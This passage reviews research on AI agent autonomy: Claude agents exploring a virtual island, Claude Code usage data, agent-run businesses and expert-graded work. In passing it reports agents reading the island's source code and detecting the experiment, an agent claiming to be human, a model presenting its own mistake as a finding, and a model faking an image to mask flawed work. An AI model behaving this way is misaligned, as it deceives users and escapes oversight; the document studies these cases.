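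Agent 9 also tested how its own movement affects a throw. A block it threw gently upwards from the ground reached a height of 8.8 units, and the same throw made while rising in a jump reached 25.6. Agent 9 inferred that a thrown block keeps the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one from the ground, but if jumping simply helps a throw, it should go higher. The throw made while falling reached 8.1 units, which fits Agent 9's inference.

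Agent 12 wrote down early that jumping barely lifted its body and that climbing was "a dead end", and it never got onto a platform in 30 hours. It drew a different figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Agent 10 thought it had juggled two blocks for 50 cycles, until it noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a thrown block takes to come down. It had been catching the blocks just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes an agent that lost several objects to the sea, laid out four blocks as a memorial, walked to each in turn and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

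To compare the runs, Cloos and colleagues watched replays and drew up a fixed list of activities, such as building a tower, drawing or bowling. Opus 4.7 divided each transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and labelled them. It also listed the activities each agent had recorded in its final memory files. Eight agents reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower of ten or more blocks. Some agents spent stretches doing nothing, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

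The labels are rough, because they come from a fixed list that limits how much variety they can show, and because the same model ran the agents and applied the labels. The replays do confirm the main differences, such as which agents reached the Spire. All 13 agents started in the same conditions, so the first differences between runs must have come from chance in the model's output. The agents' notes probably increased those differences. Agent 12, for example, read its own warning against climbing at the start of every later hour.

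### Four tests after thirty hours

Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful. They gave each experienced agent a set goal and one hour on a fresh copy of the island, and did the same with 13 agents that had never been there. The two groups had the same weights and instructions and differed only in their memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with none |
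|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

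Experience helped with three of the four goals. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so to build more, an agent has to know that the rock makes new cubes. One newcomer said that two towers were the maximum, then discovered the rock's effect by accident while exploring things it had not yet tried. It had at least five towers by the end. The fourth goal may need only skills that a newcomer can pick up within the hour.

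The comparison shows that time on the island was useful, but it does not show that free activity was the best way to spend it. A third group that spent the 30 hours on an assignment, such as mapping the island's physics, might have done better or worse. The agents also took their tests on the island where they wrote their notes, under the same rules, so the results do not show whether the notes would help anywhere else.

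### Deleting what the agents had written

To find out whether the notes caused the improvement, Cloos and colleagues chose three experienced agents and deleted every mention of one belief from each agent's files. They then ran the original and edited versions five times on each of the four goals.

- Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other goals did not change.
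- Agent 7 lost a false belief, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It then built significantly taller towers.
- Agent 1 lost its notes on jumping before a throw. Its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them.

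This is good evidence that these notes affected these skills, because nothing else about the agents changed. It doesn't show how common harmful notes are, since the researchers picked the three cases. They did not try deleting agent 12's note about climbing, which might have been the clearest test of how much harm one early mistake can do.

Six of the 13 agents discovered the technique of throwing in mid-jump, which the researchers had not known would work. The researchers had asked Codex to write the code for the island, and Codex, without being asked, had added a rule that gives a thrown object part of the thrower's speed. The technique comes close to the new uses for objects that Roli and colleagues think no algorithm can find.

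### Whether the agents were playing

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour shows four signs of play that scholars have described in people and animals. The agents made up rules for themselves, returned to activities with variations, used objects for make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake. Agent 1, for example, challenged itself to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in the position of the hour hand.

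The researchers had Claude Opus 5 score ten hours of activity by Opus 4.7 and by two smaller Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They hid the models' identities from the judge and let it count only actions with a visible result on the island. For example, a made-up rule that a ball must bounce exactly three times before each shot would earn 50 out of 100 for self-imposed structure. All three models showed the four signs, and Opus 4.7's total was about five times Haiku's on each. But the totals add up scores from separate episodes, so a model that starts more activities gets a higher total.

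Scholars of play were only partly convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the study, reports that the psychologist Gordon Burghardt, whose criteria the researchers used, agrees that the agents meet some of them. In UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that the models may be playing. She says the paper does not establish this and wants more evidence of the mental processes behind the behaviour.

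This doubt is reasonable, because a model that has read many descriptions of children's games could produce similar actions for different reasons. Cloos replies in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a Czech television report, that the activity shares some causal mechanisms with animal play and does not just look like it, since it made the agents more competent at new tasks. But an agent that handled the same objects as a chore and took notes would presumably have improved too. The tests are therefore better evidence of exploration and learning than of play, though exploration and learning matter more to the question of flexible autonomy.

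### The file that told them to be curious

A more serious objection is that the agents explored because their instructions described them as curious. Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents to test this, without SOUL.md and with a much shorter prompt that didn't call the agent a being or give it a name. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities over 30 hours.

The file alone did not produce the behaviour, either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code had the full instructions, including SOUL.md, but did much less. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each company's model ran in its own harness, so the harnesses may explain some of the difference. Even so, Claude's activity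 seems to come mostly from its training. According to *Media Monitor*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola, a co-author, stresses that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play", since it had learned from human culture and Anthropic's engineers had trained it.

The five runs without the file still included other encouragement. The memory template told the agent to label its hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which may have prompted some of the experiments. The agents also still received the message asking them to continue, and they needed it. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often signalled that it was finished. In earlier attempts without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

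The agents therefore chose their activities, but software kept prompting them to continue. Hunger keeps a mouse active without such prompts. The researchers could test how much the wording matters by replacing "continue doing whatever you want to do" with a bare report of the time and the agent's position.

Each agent was isolated in a sandbox because agents in early runs without one had explored in unplanned ways. Some read the island's source code, and some came across other agents' runs and interacted with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

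### Whose goals were they?

Whether prompted curiosity gives an agent goals of its own depends on which goals one means. Agent 9 decided to climb the Spire and agent 10 decided to juggle without being told to. They changed these goals when they failed and sometimes returned to them hours later. Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard requires an autonomous agent to select among goals but not to create its most basic ones, so this behaviour counts in the agents' favour. The agents would not meet Totschnig's stronger standard, because they did not choose their general disposition to explore, which came from the file or from training, though a mouse would not meet that standard either.

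A better comparison is how curiosity works once an animal or agent has it. A mouse's curiosity competes with hunger and fear, and exploring makes it miss meals and face danger. On the island, the agent had nothing that could run out, and nothing could hurt it. If it fell into the sea, it reappeared at its starting point. The study shows that these agents sought information when they had nothing else to do, but not that they would do so if it meant risk or loss. It also can't show whether they would balance curiosity against other needs, because they had none.

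Giving the body a battery that it has to keep charged would test both points. The researchers could also replace SOUL.md with a file describing an agent that is content and dislikes novelty. If the agent then stopped climbing and experimenting, its curiosity would look like one more instruction the model follows. Cloos told ČT24 that agents such as Claude Code and Codex can explore and play when people let them, and follow instructions exactly when told what to do.

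## Agents observed at work in the real world

The agents on the island could do as they liked because nobody was waiting for a result, but most agents work for someone who expects one. Evidence about these working agents comes from usage data, small businesses that agents run, and professional tasks that experts grade by hand.

### How long people let a coding agent run

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

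The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that it reflects growing trust, more ambitious requests and product improvements as well as better models. Anthropic concludes that people give the agent less freedom than it could handle, and compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. That comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would need only 43 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

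Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

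Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The most common causes were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
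| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking is somewhat like exploration because it gains information with little effort, but an agent that offers the user two approaches has not tried either.

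In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Almost half of all the actions were in software engineering. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not check the sessions by reading them.

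A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people up to April 2026 and reports average use of 20 hours a week. This shows how much people rely on the agent, not how independently it works. Even the length of a turn is poor evidence of flexible autonomy, because an agent that works for 45 minutes without help may have explored several solutions or followed one plan throughout.

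### A shop, a café and four radio stations

Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending business in Vending-Bench, also puts agents in charge of real businesses, starting with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the agent, called Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

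In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave $100,000, a credit card and internet access to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told Luna to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line.

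Luna's independence has limits, though it is hard to say exactly what they are. Luna told Sherwood News that it sends major decisions, such as large purchases or a change in opening hours, to a board for approval, but a language model's account of its own working arrangements is not reliable evidence. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so Luna cannot do as much harm as an ordinary manager could.

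Some problems appeared within two weeks, including muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and the shop had not made one by mid-August. In September the news site SFGate reported, after a single visit, that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

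One of Luna's failures developed over months. Luna had written an attendance policy for the staff, and when one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, it issued warnings and arranged extra training. It took no further action because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to an Andon Labs blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

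If Luna could find the policy when told to look, the text had not been lost. The failure came earlier, at the point where a manager would notice the tenth late arrival and remember that a rule covers it. Unlike hunger, a written note does not prompt an agent to act. In Luna's favour, it kept responding to the lateness for months while running the rest of the shop, and dropped only the slower process that was meant to end the problem.

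Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent in charge of others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. It understood the kitchen less well. Andon Labs reports, in a post quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), in early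 May, after about three weeks, the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

The tomatoes were a reasonable idea, given that Mona could not taste the sandwich. Mona had noticed a problem and tried to fix it, which many of the simulated shopkeepers in RetailBench did not do, but it relied on the baristas to find out that the fix was no good.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received $20, the same instructions, and control over a station's music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. They had to find their own sponsors. The stations ranged from competent to "unhinged". Because the instructions were the same, the differences must come from the models or from chance, but one station per model is too few to tell which.

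These are all single cases that one company set up, ran and publicised. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. The founders say they want to find out what agents can and cannot handle before others put them in charge, and the embarrassing stories about eggs and lost handbooks came from Andon Labs itself. The greater weakness is the lack of a similar shop run by a person for comparison. New shops under human managers also lose money, so nobody can say how much of the loss is due to Luna. By August, Luna's model was also no longer among Anthropic's strongest.

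### Research and design work that experts graded

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Earthborne Rangers tests, has tried to automate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes the method. The group gives models tasks it does regularly, such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and grades the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

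Hong and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements. All of the models' work would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The researchers had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the set because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

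In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the group's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre.

The research tasks are the most relevant to exploration. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A researcher who doubted the result would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment, which was easy to do.

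These tasks came from one organisation, whose own staff wrote the requirements and did the grading, so a different employer might have been less strict. Results are similar on a larger set of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work with a professional's on 240 freelance projects, from architecture to animation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best model in July, Claude Fable 5, matched the professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model eight months earlier.

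### Why good explorers of games explore little at work

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it can explore when a game requires it. Models explore less in open-ended work, possibly because it gives no clear signal of success. In a game, a wrong guess leaves the level unfinished, and the model has to try something else. But a mediocre research plan looks finished, and only a good judge of plans would know to start again.

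This explanation has the most evidence. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In the November round, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would give them no reason to revise a first draft. AI judges of the freelance projects were also too generous, rating GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. Models do keep trying when a reliable judge is available. For example, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions on the gravitational-wave task in EdgeBench.

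But a clear score is not enough to make agents explore. The card game Earthborne Rangers has countable objectives and 32 broad types of deck to choose from. Epoch AI found that in games meant for exploring, a single type made up between 50% and 100% of the decks each model chose, and newer models were not clearly more adventurous. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra. The models may have explored little because trying a new deck takes a whole playthrough and the luck of the cards blurs the result, whereas a key press in ARC-AGI-3 shows its effect at once. Research is more like the card game, since its trials are also slow and their results noisy.

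Training that rewards finishing is a plausible second cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. The agents on the island often signalled that they were done, even though they had nothing to finish. In one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. One might expect this from a system that had learned to make work look complete, but poor skill with 3D software would explain it equally well. To test the idea properly, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model and reward only one for trying several approaches before it answers.

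The usage data give slight evidence that users instruct agents to avoid detours. Users interrupted Claude Code in 17% of cases because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and people who want a quick answer may well ask for one from the start. However, only the last of those complaints concerns detours. Wording can change what an agent does, as changkun's guideline did for Claude, but the island agents were about as active without the file that called them curious, and Luna's instructions left it free to investigate whatever it liked.

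Epoch AI could test whether the models lack permission to explore or lack judgement by asking each one for five different research plans and then for its favourite. If the experts found a good plan among the five, the model was able to explore but had not been asked to. If it then chose one of the other plans, better instructions would not help much.
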